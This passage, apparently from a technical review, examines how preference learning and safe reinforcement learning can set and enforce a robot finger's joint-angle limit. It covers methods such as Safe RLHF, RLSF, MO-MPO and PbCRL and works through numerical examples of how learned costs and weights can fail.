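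Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, applied it to video clips from a car-racing simulation in which driving onto the grass counts as unsafe. A person first says whether each clip is safe, and picks the better clip only if both are. The program converts the answers into a target probability for the reward model to match:

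| Answers | Target probability that clip 1 is better |
|---|---|
| Only clip 1 is safe | 1 |
| Only clip 2 is safe | 0 |
| Neither is safe | 0.5 |
| Both are safe, clip 1 is better | 0.75 |
| Both are safe, clip 2 is better | 0.25 |
| Both are safe, no preference | 0.5 |

The 0.75 caps how much a task preference can count. The Bradley–Terry model gives a probability of 75% when two scores differ by about 1.1, so fitting stops widening the gap between the scores of two safe clips at that point. It never quite stops widening the gap between a safe clip and an unsafe one, because no finite difference gives a probability of 1. The row for two unsafe clips is less suitable for a joint because, like the 0-or-1 cost, it doesn't account for how far past the limit the finger goes.

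After 500 comparisons, the car drove on the grass significantly less than cars trained on plain preferences. It slowed down before turns that the others cut across, and it collected less reward. The extra questions raised the average time per comparison only from 7.1 to 7.9 seconds. Kazantzidis and colleagues also tested the method with some of the answers corrupted. Scrambling 60% of the comparisons between two safe clips lowered the reward a little and left the car on the road. Errors about safety did far more damage, and the method broke down once more than about 15% of the comparisons with an unsafe clip were wrong. A second labeller disagreed with the first on only 2% of those comparisons, excluding pairs that either labeller skipped, but green grass beside a grey road is about as easy to see as a safety limit gets, and a finger at 11° is harder to see.

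Studies of driving suggest that people only partly put safety first when they aren't told to. *ScenicRules* (2026) ranked driving rules with the safety-critical ones on top and found that this ranking disagreed with about 20% of human choices between paths. Some of that mismatch reflects disagreement among people, since the median annotator agreed with the group about 84% of the time. But separate priorities for each scene matched the choices better than one fixed order, so the weight people give safety relative to other goals probably depends on the situation.

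*Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) looks more favourable to strict priorities. Its strict ranking, which ordered paths by trajectory score, then distance to the target, then length, matched 84.9% of 146 votes, against 65.1% for an equally weighted sum. However, the score and the distance never favoured different paths, so no voter had to give up progress towards the target for a better score. An operator who wants safety-first answers would do better to ask for them explicitly.

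### A score can match the labels and still fail

Safety-first labels do not guarantee a safety-first score. Add two more throws to the example:

| Throw | Total task reward | Steps outside | Score at w = 1 | Weight above which A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | – |
| B | 12 | 5 | 7 | 0.4 |
| C | 12 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| D | 20 | 5 | 15 | 2 |

If the training data contain only pairs like A and B, a reward model with w = 1 matches every label but still ranks throws C and D above A. Throw C is the brief violation, such as a finger hitting its stop once.

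Fitting does little to raise the weight further, because the gradient is proportional to the gap between the network's predicted probability and the label. That gap is about 5% at w = 1 and 0.03% at w = 2, so weights of 2 and 20 fit the labels almost equally well. A neural network can represent more than this formula, including a steep drop in the score at exactly 10°, but its outputs are also finite, and it is just as hard to make the drop deep enough by fitting the labels.

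Reinforcement learning then searches for the throw that scores highest. Throw D may not exist when people label the clips, because the early policies that produced those clips throw badly. As the policy improves, its throws earn more task reward than any that people compared, so the effective weight is an extrapolation for those throws. A project can correct the weight by collecting new comparisons during training, but not if it labels only one fixed dataset. A technician who sees D next to A and follows the safety-first rule picks A, and the weight has to rise above 2 to fit that choice.

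In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) avoid the problem by defining "safe" before any learning starts. The operator writes the limit as a logical formula, which gives each behaviour a margin. For the finger, the margin would be 10° minus the largest angle to either side. A throw that peaks at 8° has a margin of 2°, and one that peaks at 17° has a margin of −7°. Preferences determine only the weights that multiply these margins, and the weights must be positive. Since a positive weight cannot turn a negative margin into a positive one, the 17° throw can never outrank the 8° throw.

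But the guarantee applies to the whole formula. If the formula also requires the ball to land near its target, a safe throw that misses also gets a negative value, and some choices of weights would rank an unsafe throw above it. Someone also has to write down the limit first, as they do when people's choices set the weight of a hand-written penalty. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, tested an earlier version of the method with human subjects in simulated driving past a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. The method captured preferences about as well as existing methods and did notably better on safety.

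### Recovering a limit from people who want different things

Suppose nobody writes the limit down, and the technicians disagree about the task. Some like fast throws and others like soft ones, and they share only a dislike of seeing the finger bent too far. Each gives overall preferences without explaining them. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) try to recover what the preferences have in common. They assume that each person's hidden score is a personal task reward plus a shared penalty of −K for every unsafe step. The program is given neither part, only the comparisons in sets of 16, with each set from one person.

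Lin and Brown first prove that a single reward model trained on all users' answers can learn the penalty. If every user's task reward stays between −r and r at each step, two segments of L steps can differ by at most 2Lr in task reward. When the penalty K is larger than that, one unsafe step outweighs any difference in task reward, so every user prefers the safe segment, and a model trained on unlimited data ranks it higher too. For the finger, with segments of 60 steps and rewards up to 1, K would have to exceed 120.

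The experiments used K = 10 because larger penalties interfered with exploration. In one environment, the task reward goes up to 1 per step and segments have 64 steps, so the theorem requires K above 128. With K = 10, the labels there traded safety against reward rather than always putting safety first, so a segment with one unsafe step could be preferred to a safe one if it earned more than 10 extra points.

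The single model also learns what the majority wants from the task. When users disagree, it ranks behaviours by how often they would win a comparison, averaged over the crowd, so people who supply more comparisons have more influence. Lin and Brown derive the share of the data that one user must supply for the model's ranking to match that user's completely. If there are 100 behaviours, and that user ranks at least 50 others between any two that people disagree about, the share is 99/150, or 66%. Adding this learned reward to the reward for a new task therefore also pushes the robot towards what the majority wanted from the old task.

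Their alternative combines behaviours instead of rewards. An encoder network compresses each set of 16 comparisons into four numbers that describe what the person wants. The program trains a policy that takes those four numbers as an extra input, so different values produce different skills, such as a fast throw or a soft one. For a new task, it freezes the skills and trains a second policy to choose among them at every step, using only the new task's reward, which has no safety term. But if every skill keeps the finger in range, any sequence of them should too.

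Lin and Brown tested this in six simulated environments. In three, a ball-shaped robot had to stay away from hazards or behind boundaries, and in the other three, Ant, Swimmer and HalfCheetah had to obey a speed limit. None of the environments limited a joint angle. Scripted labellers stood in for two or four users who wanted different targets, speeds or directions. The table gives averages over the six environments when the second policy learned from recorded data:

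| Training | Task reward (training with the true cost = 1) | Cost (task reward alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Constrained training with the true cost | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward plus a reward learned from safety-only comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Equal blend of task reward and crowd reward | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills, trained through a learned reward | 0.93 | 0.03 |
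| Skills, trained directly on comparisons | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The skills cut violations by at least 97% without any explicit safety signal, and kept over 90% of the reward that constrained training achieved. On HalfCheetah, training on task reward alone led to 696 violations per attempt and the equal blend led to 74, while the two versions with skills had about 3 and 12.

The blend's cost depends heavily on its weight. Averaged over ten weights, it was 0.35 when all users supplied equal amounts of data and 0.45 when one supplied ten times as much as each other user. The skills' cost stayed between 0.02 and 0.04. The averages exaggerate the gap because they include weights that a careful engineer would discard, though an engineer who cannot measure the cost would have trouble knowing which ones those are. Comparisons about safety alone did as well as the true cost, which is a reason to collect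 separate task and safety labels where people can give them.

The method needs a lot of data. Each simulated user supplied 80,000 comparisons, which would take one person more than 150 hours at the pace of Kazantzidis's labellers. With fewer sets of comparisons, safety declined more than task performance. When the simulated users labelled different pairs instead of the same ones, as real annotators usually would, the cost of the version trained directly on comparisons rose from 0.02 to 0.10.

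### When annotators miss the bent finger

People watching a video overlook some violations, whereas a scripted labeller catches every one because it reads the robot's state. *SafeStage* (2026) had reviewers judge 240 rendered videos of robot manipulation with the relevant safety requirement in front of them, and still warns that brief contacts and subtle geometric changes can be hard to see. Karagulle and colleagues point out that preference methods generally assume people prefer the safe option, which becomes dangerous when people cannot tell which option is safe.

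Lin and Brown tested noisy labels by flipping answers at random. The cost went up and the task reward hardly changed. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark of scripted labellers with various human failings, had also found that preference methods often perform poorly when labels are wrong. But overlooking the finger is a systematic error. In the example of throws A and B, technicians who notice the finger pick A 95% of the time. If 20% of their answers are flipped at random, A still wins 77% of the comparisons, and the model learns the right order. If 80% of the technicians instead never notice the finger, that group sees B as worth 12 and A as worth 10, and picks B 88% of the time. Pooled with the 20% who do notice, B wins 71% of the comparisons. The fitted exchange rate falls from 1 to about 0.22, the reward model scores the throw with the over-bent finger higher, and more data will only make it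 more certain. In this example, about 46% of the technicians have to notice the finger before A wins most of the comparisons.

The method with skills might fail even earlier. The encoder can't tell a technician who overlooks the finger from one who wants wide throws, and could learn a skill to match. The second policy is trained only on task reward, so if wide throws increase that reward, it would tend to pick that skill, even if few technicians overlooked the finger. Lin and Brown did not test this case, but their discussion of cumulative limits suggests a similar problem. When people tolerate different amounts of violation, the only limit they all share is the most permissive one. Three technicians who accept 0, 5 and 20 steps outside agree only that more than 20 is too many. Switching between skills can exceed even that limit, because two skills that each stay within it may commit their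 violations at different moments.

Training the annotators should help. In driving, *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) found that safety labels were less noisy after annotators had seen calibrated examples. An easier fix for the finger is to show the joint sensor's reading next to the video on the labelling screen, or to have a program answer the safety question from the sensor log. Neither of these works for strain on a cable if the hand has no sensor that measures it.

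## Can preferences set the weight of a written joint-angle penalty?

An engineer can write the joint-angle penalty in code and use annotators' comparisons only to set its weight. The annotators then don't have to work out where the limit lies, because the code reads the angle from the joint's sensor. Their comparisons only have to show how much they mind a violation.

### A sum of readable terms

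The usual form is a weighted sum. For the finger it might be

score = w₁ × task reward − w₂ × degrees past the limit − w₃ × force − w₄ × energy

where each quantity is a total over the segment and the four weights are what the program has to learn. To use a comparison, it computes the four totals for both throws and subtracts one set from the other:

| | Throw A | Throw B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
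| Task reward | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Degrees past the limit | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| Force | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Energy | 4 | 5 | −1 |

With weights of 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, throw A scores 2 points more (−2 + 4 − 0.5 + 0.5), so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will pick A 88% of the time. Fitting the four weights to such comparisons is a logistic regression, which usually needs far fewer examples than training a neural network.

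The pairs still have to separate finger spread from other features of the throw. If every throw that spreads the finger also uses more energy, fitting cannot determine whether people disliked the spread or the energy use, and it may put most of the weight on energy. The policy could then learn an efficient throw with the finger still at 17°.

In *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration (Student Abstract)*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Liu, Kong and Zhang use this form. A language model writes the terms, which they call sub-rewards, and the program fits the weights to human preferences. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Because they cannot be negative, fitting can never turn a correctly written penalty into a bonus. Requiring them to add up to 1 still allows any ratio between two weights, and that ratio sets how much of one term offsets the other.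 For one step outside the range to cancel 3 points of task reward, the penalty's weight must be 0.75 and the task reward's 0.25. For it to cancel 75 points, the weights must be about 0.987 and 0.013.

Liu and colleagues argue that people can inspect such a reward more easily than a neural network. This is an advantage for a joint limit. If the fitted weight on the joint-angle term is close to zero, the engineer knows that the comparisons contained almost no information about the joint, and can collect better pairs or raise the weight manually. With a neural network, the engineer would have to test many hand positions to see how the output changes. The weighted sum also puts the edge of the penalty at exactly 10°, which a fitted network can only approximate.

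Preferences can only adjust the weights of terms that somebody has written. If the real problem is strain on a cable and no term measures it, no choice of weights will express it. Changing the weights also can't fix a badly shaped term, such as one that counts the steps a finger spends outside its limit but ignores how far outside it is.

After each fit, Liu and colleagues adjust the policy to the new weights by steering it along the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one term without getting worse on another. They describe this as avoiding losses on any term, which can't be literally true of a policy already on the front. If the weights shift towards the joint-angle penalty, the throw has to get worse. The method may still save a lot of retraining.

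The method was tested in simulation on four tasks, including unlocking a door and opening a cabinet. On the door task and a window-opening task, it learned faster than a method in which a language model writes the whole reward, and it nearly matched the success rate of an expert's reward. On the cabinet task, it did better than the expert's reward. The results include only success rates, so they do not show whether the fitted weights kept any quantity within a limit.

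### When a person picks the whole reward function

People can also choose between complete reward functions. In *ICPL* (In-Context Preference Learning; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes six reward functions. The program trains a policy on each and makes a video of the result. A person picks the best and worst videos. The language model then receives the two matching reward functions, with a record of how each term behaved in training, and writes six more. After five rounds, the person picks an overall winner. Yu and colleagues count this as 49 comparisons, 9 in each round and 4 at the end.

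In the first tests of the method, a program made the choices using a hidden score. On a task in which a Shadow Hand spins an object, the method scored 13.2. The best of three methods that learn a neural reward from comparisons scored 0.32, even with 15,000 comparisons. Much of that gap comes from the language model's existing ability to write reward functions, since the best of 30 functions written without any feedback scored 9.5. When volunteers chose the videos, the method scored 10.7. On a task in which a simulated humanoid has to run fast, the score was 8.39 with volunteers' choices and 8.31 without feedback, a difference much smaller than the spread between runs.

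The humanoid task involves joint angles. In the run the paper describes in detail, the volunteer's first choice was a function with terms for forward speed, upright posture, force, joint angles and action size. The volunteer was judging speed, and misjudged it slightly, because another of the six robots was faster. The joint-angle term was part of the function that came with the chosen video.

The paper says that this function penalises extreme joint angles, but the printed code does the opposite. The term is

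− 0.01 × e^(−sum of joint angles / T)

where the sum ignores the direction of each angle and T is a constant that sets how quickly the exponential falls. With every joint in its neutral position, the exponential is 1 and the robot loses 0.01 points. As the joints bend, the exponential approaches zero and the robot loses less. The code therefore rewards bending, though only very slightly. The speed term is worth about 6.4 points at 2 metres per second, so the error probably made no visible difference.

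The language model's revisions did not help. In the second round it cut T from 1 to 0.1, commenting that this would make the term more significant, but a smaller T makes the term vanish sooner as the joints move away from neutral. If the code measures angles in radians, as is usual, and the humanoid's 21 joints are each 0.2 radians (about 11°) from neutral, the exponential is 0.015 with the first setting and practically zero with the second. The sign was still reversed in round five.

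This case supports the argument for readable rewards, because anyone who reads the code can find the mistake, while a similar one in a neural network would be much harder to find. Someone still has to check the code, but a simple test would have been enough here. Computing the term with the joint at 0° and again at its stop would have shown which position scores higher.

Posture mattered more in a second task, in which Yu and colleagues asked for a humanoid that jumps like a real human. In most of the first attempts, the robot lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. The volunteer instead chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, although it never left the ground. By the last rounds the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping, and 17 of 20 other people preferred its jump to the best one produced without feedback.

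The code for the jump has another mistake, in the term that rewards the leg joints for staying near neutral. In the first four rounds, this term averages six joint angles before taking the absolute value, so a joint at 40° and another at −40° cancel out as if neither had moved. The fifth version takes the absolute values first. A penalty on several finger joints could easily contain the same mistake.

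### When a language model makes the comparisons

Jian, Wei and colleagues, in *LAPP*, have a language model judge the robot's movements. It receives two recordings as lists of numbers, with instructions about what to look for, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices, and training uses

reward = written reward + β × learned preference score

where β is a weight that the designers set. In this arrangement the written terms keep their hand-set weights, and the preferences supply one more term.

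The extra term raised success rates in three tasks with a pair of simulated Shadow Hands: from 91% to 97% at passing a ball from one hand to the other, from 92% to 99% at pouring from a kettle, and from 96% to 99% at turning a cup. Prompts could also change a four-legged robot's gait. It took 4.54 steps a second with a prompt for quick steps and 1.67 with a prompt for slow ones, compared with 2.78 under the written reward alone. If a prompt can change a robot's gait this much, one about keeping a finger near its neutral position might work too.

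Jian and colleagues did not try using preferences to set the weight of a written joint-angle penalty. In the ball task, the language model's prompts give the ball's position and speed, its distance from the fingertips and whether the attempt succeeded. In the walking tasks, they mainly give the body's speed, height and tilt and which feet touch the ground. The prompts contain no joint angles, so the policy cannot learn much about a joint limit from the comparisons.

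The written reward handles the limit instead. On flat ground, it subtracts 10 points for each radian a joint goes past its limit. The robot therefore loses 1 point per step when a joint is 0.1 radians (5.7°) over, as much as it can earn by following the commanded speed perfectly. The weight drops to 7 on stairs and 6 on slopes, and the rewards for obstacles and waves have no such term. The backflip reward has its joint-limit lines disabled, perhaps because the flip needs the joints' full range. The tests on a physical robot covered walking and climbing stairs.

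Adding a preference score can also weaken a written limit. The language model gets no information about the joint, so it may favour a movement that bends it too far, and the learned score then counteracts the penalty. For the backflip, the designers set β to 50 instead of 1 because some written terms were so large that the preferences would otherwise have had little effect. At that weight, the preference score could easily have outweighed a joint penalty of ordinary size.

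In *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, a language model compares movements separately for speed tracking, stability and smoothness, and a network learns one score for each. The engineers then set the weights by hand, at 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1 on flat ground, with 0.25 for smoothness on stairs. Separate questions are easier to answer than one overall question, and an operator could add a fourth question about the joint.

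As it stands, though, the method removes the joint-limit penalty altogether. The expert-designed reward it replaces includes a penalty of 10 for exceeding a joint limit, and none of the three questions mentions joint angles. The policies matched or beat those trained on the expert's reward in four simulated environments, but the scores measured how well the robot followed its commands, so exceeding a joint limit would not by itself have lowered them.

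### Why the weights are hard to set

The expert's reward in *MAPL* gives joint-limit violations a weight of 10 and squared joint acceleration a weight of 0.00000025. Acceleration still matters, even though the joint-limit weight is 40 million times the acceleration weight, because squared accelerations can be large. If each of the robot's 12 joints accelerates at 500 radians per second squared, the squares add up to 3 million and the penalty is 0.75 points.

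The right weight depends even on the choice of units. Suppose the finger is 7° past its limit and the penalty uses the square of the excess. The square is 49 in degrees and about 0.015 in radians, so an engineer who switches from degrees to radians and keeps the old weight makes the penalty about 3,300 times weaker.

Fitting the weights to comparisons largely solves the problem of units. If a term's unit changes, its fitted weight can change to compensate, and the predictions stay the same. But the weight alone doesn't show how important the term is. To compare importance, the engineer should multiply each weight by the typical size of its term, or scale all the terms to a similar range before fitting.

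*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) is a set of simulated care tasks, such as feeding a person or scratching an itch. Each simulated person has preferences about the force of contact, the robot's speed and how often it makes new contact. The designers set the ranges and weights of these preferences by hand or at random rather than learning them from comparisons. To control their scale, the program then adjusts the weights so that all the preferences together account for 40% to 50% of the robot's maximum reward per step.

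The formula for force and speed would suit a joint limit quite well. It gives 1 anywhere inside the preferred range, and outside it

e^(−(distance from the middle of the range)² / (2 × half-width²))

For a range of −10° to 10°, the half-width is 10°. The value is 1 at 9.9°, about 0.60 at 10.1° and 0.14 at 20°. Crossing the limit therefore lowers the value sharply, and the policy still has a reason to prefer 11° to 20°. However, a budget also limits how many points the policy can lose for a violation. If three preferences equally share a budget of 0.45 points a step, moving the finger from 9° to 20° reduces the score by only 0.13 points.

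### Limiting how far each term may move the policy

Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, got rid of the weights. Their method, MO-MPO, never adds the rewards together. It keeps a separate estimate for each objective of how much future reward an action will bring, and asks how that objective alone would change the policy. The answer is a new set of action probabilities:

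new probability ∝ old probability × e^(estimate / η)

The constant η controls how strongly the estimate changes the probabilities. The designer sets it indirectly, by choosing a bound, ε, on how far the new probabilities may be from the old ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this distance and is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The program finds the η that makes the distance equal to ε. It then fits a single policy to the results for all the objectives.

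If a policy is equally likely to keep the finger in or spread it, and the joint-angle objective favours keeping it in, then ε = 0.01 lets the objective raise that probability from 50% to about 57%. With ε = 0.002, the limit is about 53%. Rescaling the penalty, whether by multiplying it by 20 or by changing degrees to radians, doesn't affect these probabilities because η changes by the same factor.

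Suppose the task favours spreading the finger, with ε = 0.01, and the joint favours keeping it in, with ε = 0.002. The probability of keeping the finger in would fall to 43% under the task alone and rise to 53% under the joint alone. A policy that fits both equally well ends up at 48%, so over many updates the finger spreads.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the effect of reward scale on a small problem with three actions and two rewards. When they multiplied the first reward by 20, a weighted sum favoured that reward's best action even when its weight was 0.1 and the other reward's was 0.9. MO-MPO's choices did not change. In a harder test, a simulated humanoid had to run while saving energy. When the energy penalty was ten times as large, the weighted sum no longer produced fast runners, but MO-MPO still did.

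They also trained a simulated Shadow Hand to press a block and turn a dial while avoiding "pain", a penalty for hitting objects at high speed. This penalty is closer to a measure of hardware wear than a count of steps outside a range would be. MO-MPO found a slightly better range of compromises between task and pain than the weighted sum, scoring 16.4 against 16.2 for the block and 15.4 against 14.4 for the dial on a standard measure. On a real robot arm that had to push a peg into a hole, MO-MPO learned to insert the peg and keep the forces on the wrist low at the same time, while the weighted sums learned one aim first and neglected the other. The comparison on the real arm used only one trained policy for each setting.

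The method has two drawbacks for a joint limit. First, it bounds the joint objective's influence on each update rather than the angle, so a policy can satisfy every ε and still hold the finger at 15°. An operator who needs the 10° limit to hold would still want a threshold on the cost. Second, people's comparisons cannot set ε the way they set a weight. A weight gives every throw a score that can be checked against people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model. Because ε doesn't score throws, the engineer would have to train several policies with different bounds and ask technicians which one throws best, much as ICPL does with reward functions.

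### Has anyone collected preferences about joint angles?

No one in these six projects clearly judges whether a joint stayed within its range. The joint-angle terms in ICPL and *LAPP* came from a language model or from engineers, and the comparisons were about other things. *MAPL* has a joint-limit penalty only in the reward it replaces. Liu and colleagues mention efficiency, stability and energy as typical objectives, and *Assistax* covers force, speed and contact. One of MO-MPO's tasks scores how closely a humanoid's joints follow recorded human movement, but no one makes comparisons in that task. Six projects are a small sample, so an experiment with labels about joint limits may well exist.

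The closest case is the volunteer who guided the jumping humanoid. That person's choices led the robot to bend its legs more, to make the jump look natural. This shows that people can express a preference about posture without mentioning an angle, but not that they can keep a joint within a barely visible limit through their preferences.

The ball task in *LAPP* would be a convenient place to test this. An engineer could add the angle of the forefinger's joint 4 to the numbers given to the language model, along with an instruction to prefer throws that keep it within 10°, and compare the result with that of an ordinary written penalty. The language model's answers for a full training run cost about $3.

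## Can a safety cost and its threshold be learned from comparisons?

If an engineer can write a joint-angle term, people's judgements are needed only to set its weight. If nobody can write the term, as with strain on a cable, those judgements have to supply both the cost and the threshold above which it is too high. The usual approach is to ask about the task and safety separately. For each pair of throws, a technician gives a *task preference*, such as which throw placed the ball better, and a *safety preference*, such as which was easier on the finger. One network learns a reward from the task preferences, and another learns a cost from the safety preferences. Training then uses these in the constrained problem instead of a hand-written reward and cost.

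Lin and Brown object that this approach requires people to separate the two objectives in advance, and they regard an unknown mixture of objectives as more realistic. That is a fair description of existing preference data, but a team collecting new preferences can ask about each objective separately.

### A safety label marks the limit

Comparisons can rank throws by cost, but Bradley–Terry scores have no zero point to mark the limit. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, describes the usual remedy of adding a convention, such as requiring all the scores to sum to zero. This makes the scores unique as long as the comparisons link all the items, directly or through a chain, but the zero it sets is unrelated to what the finger can withstand.

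Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, gave the zero a meaning while training a chatbot. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for preference learning with language models.) Their annotators gave every response a *safety label*, which was "safe" only if the response posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness.

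The cost network learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. The rankings enter through the Bradley–Terry formula, with the more harmful response as the "winner". For the labels, Dai and colleagues imagine an extra response that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and they set its cost to 0. An unsafe label then counts as a comparison in which the real response was more harmful than the imaginary one, and a safe label counts as the reverse. This gives

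P(unsafe label) = 1 / (1 + e^−cost)

Nobody has to write the imaginary response, because the formula uses only its cost. For the finger, the imaginary response would be a throw that strains the joint exactly as much as the operator will accept. A throw with a learned cost of 2 has an 88% chance of being labeled unsafe, and one with a cost of −1 has a 27% chance.

Suppose a technician labels throw A safe and throw B unsafe, and says that B was harder on the finger. The table shows how badly two sets of costs fit these answers, using the negative logarithm of the probability of each answer:

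| | Cost of A | Cost of B | Misfit to the comparison | Misfit to the two labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | −1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Both costs raised by 5 | 4 | 7 | 0.05 | 4.02 | 4.07 |

Raising both costs by the same amount doesn't change the comparison, but it puts A's cost on the wrong side of zero, and training on the labels moves it back.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of 0 or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they settled for a limit on the average:

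expected cost + d ≤ 0

where d is an offset that the designer picks, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. A Lagrange multiplier enforces it.

Averaging is a bigger problem with a learned cost than with a hand-written one, because learned costs can be negative. If three throws have a cost of −2 and a fourth has a cost of 3, the average is −0.75, which meets the limit even though one throw in four is clearly unsafe. With the 0-or-1 cost, a safe step adds nothing, so it can't cancel a violation elsewhere. An offset of d = 1 would catch this case, since −0.75 + 1 is above zero, but the right offset depends on how far below zero the costs of safe throws fall. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint.

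Still, the method worked well for the chatbot. Over three rounds of labelling and training, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also found the responses more helpful. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, and none matched the adjustable multiplier. Using a plain safety classifier as the cost reduced harm much less than the combined cost network did, probably because a classifier is trained only to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, while the rankings also show which of two unsafe responses is worse.

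Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also made the labels modestly more consistent, with little extra effort. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% about safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. When researchers checked a tenth of the work, they approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the overall ones.

### Finding the unsafe steps

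A chatbot's response can have a single cost for the whole text, but a throw consists of many steps, and training works much better when the cost is assigned to the steps that caused the trouble. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) learns a cost of 0 or 1 for each step from labels on longer stretches. Its method, reinforcement learning from safety feedback (RLSF), uses no comparisons and assumes that the operator already knows the threshold and needs to learn only the cost.

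An evaluator watches an attempt and labels each segment as safe, or as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe step. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because people apply it more consistently than a rule about how many unsafe steps are too many.

In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps. But if each of 60 steps is safe with probability 0.9, the product is about 0.002, and over longer segments it shrinks so far that training becomes unstable. RLSF therefore copies the segment's label to every step in it and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. Unsafe steps always get the correct label. Safe steps get a mixture, depending on the segments they appear in, and with enough data the classifier estimates

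P(step is safe) = appearances in safe segments / all appearances

The cost is 1 if this falls below one half.

The shortcut can make a safe angle look unsafe. Suppose a forefinger always passes through 6° on its way out to 15°. If 6° appears 300 times in safe segments and 500 times in unsafe ones, its estimated probability of being safe is 0.375, and the program counts it as a violation. A classifier that also receives the finger's speed might tell the two situations apart. Shorter segments would also reduce the problem, and one-step segments would eliminate it.

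For hardware, this error is at least the safer kind. Chirra and colleagues prove that the ideal classifier never underestimates the true cost, so a policy that meets the threshold on the learned cost also meets it on the true one. The proof assumes that the feedback covers every state and that the evaluator never misses a violation. The second assumption fails if, for example, a technician overlooks a bent finger.

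RLSF was tested in simulation, with a program that read the true cost standing in for the evaluator. Labels for whole attempts were enough for simple speed limits. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker with a speed limit and a threshold of zero, RLSF broke the limit in 0.05% of steps and earned a reward of 2,783, against 2,947 for the best run of a method that was given the true cost. Some position limits were harder. A robot that had to circle inside a boundary crossed it in 1.9% of steps, against 0.4% for the best run with the true cost, and earned a fifth less reward than that run.

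For tasks with small obstacles, Chirra and colleagues had to use one-step segments because the robot touches the obstacles so briefly. They did the same for driving, where every longer segment from the untrained policy would have been unsafe. An untrained hand might have the same problem if its finger leaves the allowed range in every throw. But labelling single steps makes little sense for a joint angle, because a person would be judging frame by frame what the sensor measures exactly.

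RLSF requests labels only for attempts that contain enough states the evaluator has not seen, so it makes fewer queries as the policy stabilizes. In one comparison, this took about 1,950 queries on average and worked better than choosing attempts at random or by the classifier's uncertainty with a budget of 2,000. Chirra and colleagues also used a cost learned with a simple rolling robot to train a four-legged one to avoid the same obstacles, and the cost stayed within the threshold. To make this transfer possible, they withheld all information about the robot's own body from the cost network. A joint limit is entirely about the robot's own body, so a cost learned for the finger on one robot hand would probably not transfer to a different hand.

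### The right order can give the wrong average

RLSF requires a known threshold, while Safe RLHF learns one through its labels. Unfortunately, a learned cost can rank every attempt correctly, put every attempt on the right side of the limit, and still get the average wrong. Suppose the true cost is the number of degrees past 10°, added up over a throw, and the threshold is 20:

| | True cost | Learned cost |
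|---|---|---|
| Throw 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Throw 2 | 10 | 15 |
| Throw 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Throw 4 | 90 | 25 |
| Average | 30 | 17 |

The throws have the same order in both columns, and only throw 4 exceeds 20 in either. But the true average is 30 and the learned average is 17. The constrained problem limits the average, so the learned cost would satisfy the limit and training on it would lower the multiplier.

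More labels of the same kind do little to correct this. A gap of 7 between throws 3 and 4 already gives a 99.9% probability that a person will call throw 4 worse. Widening the gap to the true 75 would raise that to nearly 100%, so the fit would hardly improve and training barely changes the network. The safety label for throw 4 also does little, because a cost 5 above the limit already gives a 99.3% probability of an unsafe label.

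Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that this kind of error is typical. True safety costs tend to have a long upper tail because one violation often leads to more. A robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to be near others. Learned costs are more symmetric, so they understate the rare disasters that dominate the true average. Whether joint costs have such a tail depends on how the cost is counted. A finger that gets stuck behind the ball could stay bent for the rest of the throw and accumulate a large total cost, but if each step costs 0 or 1, the total can't exceed the number of steps.

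### A margin for unsafe attempts

Li and colleagues propose a remedy called preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL). It keeps the safety comparisons and labels of Safe RLHF but makes three changes.

The most important change is a margin, δ. In Safe RLHF, an unsafe attempt should have a cost above 0. In PbCRL, it should have a cost above δ, while a safe attempt should still have a cost below 0. The misfit for an unsafe attempt becomes

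−log [ 1 / (1 + e^−(cost − δ)) ]

The gradient of this expression measures how hard training pushes the cost, and a negative gradient pushes it up:

gradient = −1 / (1 + e^(cost − δ))

For an unsafe throw with a learned cost of 0.5, the gradient is −0.38 without a margin and −0.62 with a margin of δ = 1, so each training step pushes the cost up about 1.6 times as hard with the margin. At a cost of 3, the gradients shrink to −0.05 without the margin and −0.12 with it, but the margin now makes the push 2.5 times as strong.

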